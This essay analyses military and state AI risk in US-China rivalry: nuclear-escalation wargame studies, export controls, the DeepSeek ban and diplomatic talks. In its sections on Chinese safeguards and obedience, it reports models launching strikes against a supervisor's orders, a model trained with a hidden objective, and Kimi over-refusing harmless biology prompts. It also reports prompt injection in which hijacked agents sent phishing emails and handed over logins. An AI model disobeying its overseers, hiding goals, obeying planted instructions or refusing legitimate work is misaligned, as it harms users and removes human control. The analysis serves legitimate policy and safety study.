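If a ruler automates his army before anyone can control the machines, his ambition and their faults together create a danger that neither would create alone. Several more immediate risks also arise from a state's aims combined with the technology's faults.

| Risk | What the state contributes | What the technology contributes |
|---|---|---|
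| Escalation in a crisis | A confrontation, a deadline and a staff that relies on AI | Aggressive or erratic advice |
| Rushed deployment | Fear that a rival will field its system first | Faults that more testing would have found |
| Hijacked software agents | An intelligence service that wants a foreign company's data | An agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email |
| Repeated accidents | Officials who punish bad news | A fault that its engineers never hear about |

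### Language models in simulated crises

Nobody can test a language model in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers use games. In an early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run invented countries, while another model worked out the consequences of each move. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), all five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful moves were more common than violent ones, but in rare cases most of the models turned to violence or nuclear attack.

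Those models are obsolete, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which did not have to match what they had announced. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. These percentages appear to rest on only 14 games per model, so the difference between Claude and GPT-5.2 is three games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

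GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A tester who had run only the games without deadlines would have judged it cautious, and perhaps too cautious, because it lost all of those it played against other models. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario.

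The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen move with a more violent one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident. GPT-5.2 twice chose an extreme step that a random accident then turned into all-out nuclear war. Both wars required an aggressive decision as well as a malfunction.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use than Payne did. They asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend one of five responses in 76 crisis scenarios, varying which real country was seeking advice. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, though models recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. The difference between the studies most likely arose because Jensen's models gave a single piece of advice, whereas Payne's played many turns against an opponent and could win or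 lose. Neither study's figure is therefore a general estimate of how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike.

The more worrying result for a military user is that the advice was unstable, so two officers who asked the same question could receive very different answers. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek the figure was 42%. Consistent advice was not always more restrained, however, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

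Even the language of the question can change a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same history of nine escalating rounds and let them decide only the tenth. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues. The imaginary government had the same aims in both languages, so the difference comes from the technology.

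The developer's country explains little about how often a model recommended nuclear options. GLM and DeepSeek, which did so most often, are Chinese, but so is ERNIE, which did so least. The country being advised made a larger difference. Models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers advising North Korea and 10% of those advising the United States. This gap could partly reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine, so it is not necessarily a bias.

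### From a game to a command staff

The results of these games are hard to apply to a real headquarters because the conditions would differ. Touchent presented the decision as an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. A staff using an ordinary commercial model might get the same refusals, though a government could remove them from an open-weight model or order a version without them.

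Officers can also ask for more information, consult allies or make a conditional offer. Jensen and colleagues reran some crisis prompts with "None of the above" added as an option, and models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. In those answers, they mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, for example by backing diplomacy with pressure.

The largest gap is that neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compared the models with officers facing the same choices, so their results do not establish that the models are more aggressive than people. An earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US-Chinese war game without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. To estimate how a model's advice affects a real staff, researchers would have to give it to some officers and not others, then compare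 their decisions.

All nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises are only stated aims, and a president can keep such a promise while choosing from options drafted by software.

Older automation shows how people can defer to a machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. The system had misidentified the British plane as an enemy missile. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the batteries worked largely automatically and that their crews had been trained to trust the software. An elected government ran these batteries, but its courts and voters could not protect the pilots in the seconds before firing. Rules requiring a second check might have protected them.

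### How fear of a rival cuts testing

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states have each built a targeting system and must decide whether to test it for another year. The state that fields its system first gains 5 points and the other loses 5. Without the extra year of testing, a system has a 10% chance of a failure that loses its owner 30 points, so the expected loss from rushing is 3 points. One state's results would be as follows.

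| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| This state tests | 0 | −5 |
| This state rushes | 2 | −3 |

Each state does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and end up with −3 instead of the 0 they would have had if both had tested. If the chance of failure were 20%, the expected loss would be 6 and both would do better to test. A race therefore happens only if leaders think the advantage outweighs the expected loss from failure. They may be wrong about either, and an intelligence report that exaggerates a rival's progress can start a race by itself.

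Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a mathematical model in 2016 to show that teams can take more risks when they know how close their rivals are, because a team in a near tie has the most to gain from neglecting safety.

Some evidence suggests that American officials accept this trade. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half, to 46 people, and in January 2026 he told the department in his AI strategy to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The strategy only states an aim, while the staff cut reduced testing capacity. But Hegseth justified the cut by saying that some of the office's work was redundant, so it is weak evidence that he acted out of fear of China. A document showing that officials shortened a particular test because a Chinese system was about to enter service would be stronger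 evidence.

Company behaviour is also ambiguous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on a scorecard in which seven outside reviewers graded nine developers. Preparation for existential risks was the weakest category across the industry. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the scorecard, has long campaigned for strong action on these risks. Even if the grades are fair, a company may drop a safety pledge because it fears a domestic competitor rather than a foreign government.

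Armies also have a reason to resist pressure to field AI that they cannot properly control, since a weapon that fails may kill their own troops. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examined whether smaller wars could push governments to field such AI. They call this "plausible but highly conditional", depending on how much safety measures reduce speed or capability and how much commanders value predictable systems. If careful testing also made a system work better in battle, competition could even encourage such testing.

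### Why some Chinese models had weak safeguards

Two of the best-known findings about Chinese safeguards measure different things. In the first, CAISI tested AI agents, which read emails and web pages as they work. Attackers can hide instructions in that material, such as an order to send them the user's passwords. Agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on American models. Remler reports that hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded malicious software and handed over login details.

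The ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since it could mean 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%. In another test that Remler cites, attacks of this kind succeeded almost 77% of the time against DeepSeek-R1 and 27% of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview, which is a much smaller ratio. Both tests found DeepSeek less secure, but neither supports a general claim that Chinese models are 12 times more dangerous.

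An agent that obeys a stranger's email is failing its operator, so this is a fault by the technology test. Any criminal can exploit it, but the Chinese state could have an advantage because a 2021 regulation requires Chinese organisations to report security flaws to the authorities before disclosing them publicly. If a developer reported a new way to hijack its agents, and an intelligence service used it to steal from a foreign bank before the bank could protect itself, the theft would be a mixed risk, since it would need both the flaw and the service's interest in the bank. The regulation shows how this could happen, but proving that it did would require traces of an attack and evidence of who knew about the flaw beforehand.

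The second finding is that refusal rates on a test of harmful biology questions fell across successive model releases, then later recovered. The rate fell from 98% to 6% for Tencent's Hunyuan models, from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's Doubao models, and from 34% to less than 1% for MiniMax's models. A model that answers these questions is doing what its user wants, so the danger is misuse rather than a failure to obey.

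Remler links the falls to the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Commercial haste is a better explanation than Chinese regulators' focus on political content or open release, because a developer under pressure to release a reasoning model may not check whether the old safeguards still work. The regulators' focus cannot by itself explain a fall and a recovery unless it changed at the same times. Open release does not explain them either, because the test measured what the models refused before anyone altered them, and ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed.

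Remler thinks the developers restored refusals only because public tests had exposed the fall, and that they were trying to improve their scores rather than fix their models. The timing is consistent with that, but also with developers learning of a fault and repairing it. Either way, the Chinese state bears some responsibility for allowing the weaker models onto the market, because its mandatory security assessment either did not cover biology properly or did not stop models that failed.

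Weak biological safeguards were also common outside China. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, covered models from 15 developers around the world. On the test that Remler cites, only 40% of these models refused more than 80% of the harmful questions, and 35% refused fewer than half. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes weaknesses in the safeguards of every system the institute tested, though some safeguards took much more effort to defeat.

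A high refusal rate can also be misleading. *RefusalBench*, by Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic, contains 47 sets of three biology prompts that differ only in how risky they are. In results published by their organisation, Applied Scientific Intelligence, nine models reliably refused clearly dangerous prompts. Of these, Grok 4.20 also refused 3% of harmless prompts, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 refused 91%. Kimi would be nearly useless to an honest biologist, who would have a reason to switch to a less careful model. Hunyuan's original 98% refusal rate may likewise have reflected a general reluctance to discuss biology rather than good judgement about danger.

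Open release prolongs any such lapse, because people can keep using a weak version after the developer has fixed the next one. Beijing is partly responsible for the policy of open release. The Wire China reports that Xi urged an audience in July 2026 to "encourage open-source", the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not consider the open release of Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 or DeepSeek V4 an unacceptable risk. But CNAS (2026) notes that the Commerce Ministry had already called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) to discuss limits on foreign access, including a possible ban on public release.

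The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan also encouraged open models, so by the government test, much of the risk from open release would remain under a government with stronger courts and elections.

### Whether China is more prone to AI accidents

In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley argued that the greatest AI danger from China was an accident, not deliberate misuse. They wrote that Beijing is lax about technological hazards and has a long record of mishandling crises. Its leaders push hard to catch up in new technologies, while officials have reasons to hide failures from their superiors and the public. A small fault can then grow or recur elsewhere because the people who could fix it do not know about it.

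China's record of concealment is the best evidence for this argument. The authorities hid the extent of the SARS outbreak for months in 2002 and 2003, and in January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, who had warned colleagues about a new virus. An engineer who found that an army's AI confused ambulances with missile launchers could face similar pressure to keep quiet.

Airline safety shows that China's political system does not prevent it from running a dangerous technology safely. Chinese airlines had frequent fatal crashes in the 1990s, but after stricter regulation they went from August 2010 to March 2022 without one, and the same party ruled throughout. Secrecy reappeared, however, after a China Eastern jet crashed in 2022, killing 132 people. The regulator later refused a request to release its findings, saying that disclosure could endanger national security. China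 may therefore be good at preventing known types of accident but still poor at letting outsiders learn from new types, of which AI is likely to produce many.

Chinese AI policy has also changed since Drexel and Kelley wrote. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-assisted biology as risks. It also reported that a standards body had issued a third version of its safety framework and that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages. *AI Safety in China #24* reported that the World Internet Conference, which has close ties to the internet regulator, had published a report proposing cross-border warnings and emergency procedures for halting a model's deployment.

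Most of these are aims or rules. Remler points out that an earlier version of the safety framework also listed "challenges to existing social order" as a safety risk. On the results so far, Concordia AI reported in May that frontier models' safeguards against misuse were improving but their safety against loss of control had stagnated.

American developers are not reassuring either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Zhipu had all spoken about existential risks without producing quantitative safety plans. Democracies have an advantage when reporters, courts or legislators can expose a failure, but this depends on the failure not being secret. A fault in a classified American targeting system might stay hidden for as long as one in a Chinese system.

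Drexel and Kelley are probably right that concealment makes repeated accidents more likely, but nobody has shown that China has had more AI accidents than other countries, relative to how much it uses AI. Counting published incidents could not settle this, because countries that conceal accidents would look safer than they are.

### When obedience makes matters worse

An AI system that obeys its operators is less likely to escape their control, but more useful to an operator who wants to do harm. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which models in war games launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. A more obedient model would have followed those orders, but it would also have launched a strike if the supervisor had ordered one.

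Which danger matters more depends on who gives the orders. Let a be the probability that the AI obeys, q the probability that the ruler orders an atrocity, M the harm if the AI carries it out, and L the harm if the AI disobeys and acts by itself. A rough formula is:

Expected harm = a × q × M + (1 − a) × L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system causes 100 units of harm when it obeys an order to commit an atrocity and 40 when it disobeys any order. Engineers then raise its obedience from 50% to 90%. Expected harm falls from 22.5 to 8.5 under a constrained government with a 5% chance of ordering an atrocity, but rises from 50 to 58 under a ruler with a 60% chance. Better obedience reduces expected harm only if the chance of such an order is below 40%, the ratio of the two harms (40/100).

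A robot that stands still when told to shoot a crowd does no harm, but the formula treats all disobedience as equally dangerous. Developers could in principle train AI to refuse unlawful orders while still letting people correct it or switch it off. To limit the trade-off, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend making safeguards harder to remove, monitoring and restricting AI from the outside, and above all better governance. The technical measures would do little against a ruler who owns the model and employs the people monitoring it, and he could use that monitoring to detect any system that refused him.

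Security fixes involve the same trade-off. A technique that stops AI agents from obeying hidden instructions protects a hospital, but it also protects a secret police force's software from dissidents trying to mislead it.

### Counting a mixed risk once

Double counting happens when an assessor enters the same harm under both the state and the technology. Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a common security formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an intelligence service tries to hijack a bank's AI agent, a 40% chance that the attempt works, and a loss of 100 if it does. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20.

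In the decomposition used earlier, the whole 20 belongs in the mixed part, because either stopping the service or securing the agent would remove it. A minister who added an espionage analyst's 20 to a security analyst's 20 would count the same loss twice and expect 40. Partial measures also overlap. Halving either the threat or the vulnerability alone saves 10, but halving both saves only 15.

Published lists of risks make double counting easy. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) describes five ways in which military AI could make war between the two countries more likely. One is a Chinese military advantage, which would grow if the AI worked perfectly. Others, including AI's effects on decision-making and on command networks, can also involve errors. An assessor who enters all five as risks from the Chinese state, and then adds "unreliable military AI" to a list of general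 risks, will count some errors twice.

To avoid double counting, an assessment should enter each harm from mixed risks once, in a separate column, and record which change would remove it. Kempkey and colleagues warn that treating dangers separately may count a shared cause more than once and may also miss how the dangers strengthen each other. A race that cuts testing makes bad advice in a crisis more likely, and a crisis gives both sides a new reason to race.

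## Choosing a response to each kind of risk

A measure that reduces one part of a risk can increase another. In the earlier invented example, the state part of the harm was 8, the technology part 3 and the mixed part 12, and the baseline was 2. Suppose chip controls cut the state part to 6 but also make both sides field military AI with less testing, which raises the mixed part to 15. Total harm rises from 25 to 26, even though the controls slowed the rival's army as intended.

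| Measure | What it mainly reduces | What it may raise | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | State part, for military uses that need many chips | Mixed part, if they lead to less testing | Chip shortages in Chinese units, but no measured effect on military strength |
| Bans on a rival's models in government | State and mixed parts, such as data theft and hijacked agents | Little, apart from the cost of replacements | No public sign that US agencies were using DeepSeek |
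| Published testing of foreign models | Technology part and private misuse | Misuse, if results advertise a dangerous model | Refusal rates recovered after public tests, for unclear reasons |
| Safety talks between rivals | Technology and mixed parts | State part, if shared methods help censors | Announced agreements without published procedures |
| Limits on a government's own surveillance and command of AI | State part of its own programme | Weakness against a rival without such limits | Congress ended bulk collection of phone records |

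### Chip export controls

According to Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, the most advanced AI chip that China could buy in November 2026 was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and only under licence (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

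The controls matter more for uses that require more chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a censor checks a billion messages a day, each check takes 500 tokens (fragments of words), and one chip processes 10,000 tokens a second. The censor would need about 580 chips. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips or more. A shortage can therefore delay a new model while hardly affecting censorship or propaganda.

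Military use falls somewhere in between, since an army needs chips at many headquarters. The limits on renting will probably affect companies more than soldiers, because a unit on a closed network cannot send its data to a rented server abroad. The limits could still affect the PLA indirectly, by making the open-weight models it downloads less capable. Criminals download the same models, so the limits may also reduce some private misuse.

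WireScreen's records of failed tenders and chip shortages are good evidence that the controls have made things harder for Chinese units, but not of how much weaker the PLA is as a result. The gap between American and Chinese models doesn't measure this either, because nobody knows how large it would have been without controls.

Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, and that he thought it was probably many years behind in doing so. The low number of orders has at least two possible explanations. Beijing may be discouraging purchases, in which case allowing more H200 sales would change little. Or Chinese companies may have been renting enough computing power abroad, in which case orders should rise now that Washington has restricted such rentals.

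The controls could also increase other risks. A developer short of chips might cut safety tests to save them for training, though there is no direct evidence that this has happened. According to analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), the new restrictions threaten the fragile détente between the two countries, on which any safety talks depend. A longer American lead would reduce the danger of loss of control only if American developers used it to test more carefully.

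### The order against DeepSeek

The US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back* (2026) puts the number of agencies at 102. The order is dated 24 July 2026, but it first became public on 19 October, and the Federal Register, the government's official journal, printed it the next day.

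Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models but excludes national security systems, and that agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception. If that period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before contractors could read the order. The order does not bind private businesses or individuals, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

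The legal basis is a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. Under it, a council of officials reviews a supplier and recommends action. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence, and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains.

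DHS's reasons were that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the intelligence services wide access to private companies' systems, and that officials' prompts could reveal sensitive information. It also said the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

These reasons apply to different products. An official who types a secret into DeepSeek's own app sends it to a server in China, which is a state risk. An agency that runs the open-weight model on its own computers sends nothing to DeepSeek, so its main danger is hijacking, which is a technology or mixed risk. Banning the app deals with the first problem. An agency could also deal with the second by testing the model and restricting what it can do, as it should with any model that is easy to hijack.

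The day after the order became public, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China opposed "the overstretching of the concept of national security" and would protect its companies' rights (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*, Associated Press). DeepSeek itself had not responded to a request for comment, although the article's headline attributes the reply to the company.

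Mao has a point, because DHS relied heavily on what Chinese law permits. But a government can reasonably avoid a supplier even when the evidence is too weak to accuse that supplier of spying. Suppose replacing a DeepSeek tool costs an agency $100,000 and a leak would cost $10 million. The replacement is worth the money if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing a leak.

The order's practical effect may be small. ChinaTechNews found no public sign that agencies had been running DeepSeek, and the order names only one Chinese developer, although the same intelligence law applies to Alibaba and Moonshot. The order also does nothing to stop distillation. In September three US security agencies alleged that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker allegation than saying the government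 directed it. Only the American developers can detect and block the accounts involved.

### Published tests

Most of the six recommendations Remler wrote for CNAS are about finding out what Chinese AI can do. He wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, and a report on China's AI industry twice a year. Commerce would also set testing practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. The Department of Energy would run classified tests, the government's cybersecurity agency would issue warnings, and the State Department would meet close allies every month.

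Assessments need to be fast because attackers can download an open-weight model on the day it is released. When Remler wrote in June 2026, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late. But some faults take longer than 72 hours to find. In Payne's war games, GPT-5.2 looked cautious until it faced a deadline. It would make sense to publish the results of quick tests for hacking and hijacking first, and the results of slower tests later.

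Sorting the risks also shows who needs each test result. A bank needs to know whether a new model can write exploits, whoever might use it, so a hacking test mainly concerns private misuse. A company choosing an AI agent needs the result of the hijacking test. An education ministry choosing a chatbot needs to know whether it repeats party positions, and only this third test is aimed at the risks of state AI programmes. The US government's main 2026 assessments omitted that test, so they mostly measure general risks even though they cover a rival's models.

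Testing protects people only if someone acts on the results. Some Chinese models began refusing more biology requests again, possibly because their developers acted on test results. Publishing results can also do harm, since criminals can learn from a report which free model to download to build working exploits. But they would probably find out anyway, and defenders have few other ways to learn this quickly.

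Remler complains that researchers and regulators have concentrated on American developers and given Chinese ones "a free pass". He is right that nobody should exempt Chinese models. Every country's models should get the same tests, because a buyer who sees only the Chinese results cannot tell whether a model from another country is safer.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. The White House published the American account as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it alongside the Chinese account. In both accounts, the dialogue covers risks and benefits, and there is a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American account uses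 the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and schedules the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese account says "in November". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope is unclear, because he referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It is therefore a stated aim, as described by an American official. Even the 20 seconds that officers spent on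 each name Lavender produced would arguably count as keeping people involved.

At the same gathering, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Remler gives a reason to distrust such calls. He argues that Chinese officials leave "AI safety" undefined abroad, hiding that at home it has an authoritarian meaning, which includes protecting the social order. Beijing also promotes the United Nations as the main forum for AI rules. He says it can build coalitions of developing countries there and exclude non-governmental organisations. If he is right, advocates of cooperation who take "safety" at face value could endorse rules that help the Chinese Communist Party censor its citizens.

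The opposing view is that accidents and loss of control threaten both the United States and China, so their governments can discuss these risks without trusting each other about anything else. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites Cold War cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union to prevent unintended nuclear detonations. In 1971, for example, the two governments agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and neither had to approve of how the other treated its citizens.

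To look for common ground on AI, Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 American and Chinese government and company documents in April 2024. They read each document line by line in its original language, labelled the risks each passage mentioned, and rated the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak. Overlap was at least moderate for every major category of risk except privacy. It was strong, for example, on transparency towards users.

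The study partly answers Remler, because it left out international declarations and used documents written for domestic readers. If Chinese officials talked about technical safety only to impress foreigners, those documents should have mentioned it much less. But governments can discuss the same topic with different aims, and the researchers did not formally measure how consistently they labelled passages. Much of the American material also came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. The September and November agreements are better evidence that the current governments are willing to talk, though not that they will change what they do.

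Both sides could avoid much of the dispute about the word "safety" by naming specific events. A duty to report that an AI agent has copied itself onto outside servers would be hard to turn into a demand for censorship, unlike a duty to report "threats to social stability". Chinese and Western scientists did this in a statement they agreed in Beijing in 2024, which included autonomous copying and deceiving regulators among its red lines.

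A channel for reporting AI incidents needs less trust than most agreements. If an American company's AI agent escaped and began breaking into Chinese power companies, Washington would want Beijing to know that it was not an attack, and Beijing would want to know how to stop it. Beijing might not believe the message, so technical logs would help. The channel also works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. An agreement to test military AI for longer would be harder to keep and would need inspections, because each side could gain by secretly breaking it.

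Talks can do little about the risks that come from how a state chooses to use AI. Beijing is unlikely to negotiate over its censorship, and a promise to keep people in charge of AI systems would not prevent an invasion that a person had ordered. Some exchanges of information could even make repression easier, because more obedient models are also more useful to censors. Negotiators should therefore start by sharing information that is of little use for repression or attack, such as why an early-warning system raised a false alarm.

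### Limits at home

A government can do most about the military, influence and political-control risks of its own AI programme. A foreign government cannot give Chinese citizens an independent court, but it can require its own police to get a warrant before they search location data bought from a broker.

Such limits could help terrorists and foreign rivals, which is the usual objection to them, but the loss of security is sometimes much smaller than officials claim. In 2014 a US government oversight board reviewed the bulk collection of phone records. It could not identify one case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

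Limits on who commands AI are less developed. In their report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that government contracts require AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. They want independent experts to look for hidden loyalties by examining models, their training data and their training code. They also recommend security strong enough to stop a company's own executives from tampering with a model. They say armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers, and no one person should control enough military AI to stage a coup.

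Some evidence suggests that audits can work. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could only use the model as a customer would, without access to its weights or training data. The hidden objective was not loyalty to a person, and a skilled plotter might hide one better, but the result supports giving auditors full access. The auditors also have to be independent of the ruler, because the Chinese Communist Party, for example, could use the same methods to check that a model was loyal to the party.

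Buying military robots from several suppliers protects against a coup less than it seems to. Suppose five companies each supply a fifth of an army's robots, and each has a 2% chance of having built a secret loyalty into them. It is very unlikely that all five are compromised, but the chance that at least one is compromised is almost 10%, compared with 2% for a single supplier. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. If so, five suppliers are safer than one only if the other robots would actively resist.

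When a government has several AI suppliers, any one company is less able to restrain it, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. A country that wants protection from both a plotting company and a lawless president needs several suppliers and a law that binds all of them.

These limits could leave an army slower than a rival's in a fight. A country could reduce that disadvantage by applying the strictest rules to forces that might be used at home. A missile-defence system at sea may need to fire within seconds, but robots guarding a parliament can wait for a second person's approval.

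### Common errors

- Reading a purchase notice as a capability. Look for a delivery record or evidence of use before writing that an army has a system.
- Treating a legal power as an act. Look for evidence that the state asked for a company's help and that the company gave it.
- Counting posts as persuasion. Ask who read the material and what they did differently afterwards.
- Exempting one's own state. Apply the government test to Washington, London or Jerusalem with the same list of limits used for Beijing, and name the court or legislature that could stop the use in question.
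- Using a rival's repression to argue about loss of control. The camps in Xinjiang are evidence of what the party will do to its citizens. They say almost nothing about whether a Chinese developer can control its agents.
- Using loss of control to argue about repression. A government that tests its models carefully may still jail its critics, and an American laboratory's accident does not make Chinese surveillance any less harmful.
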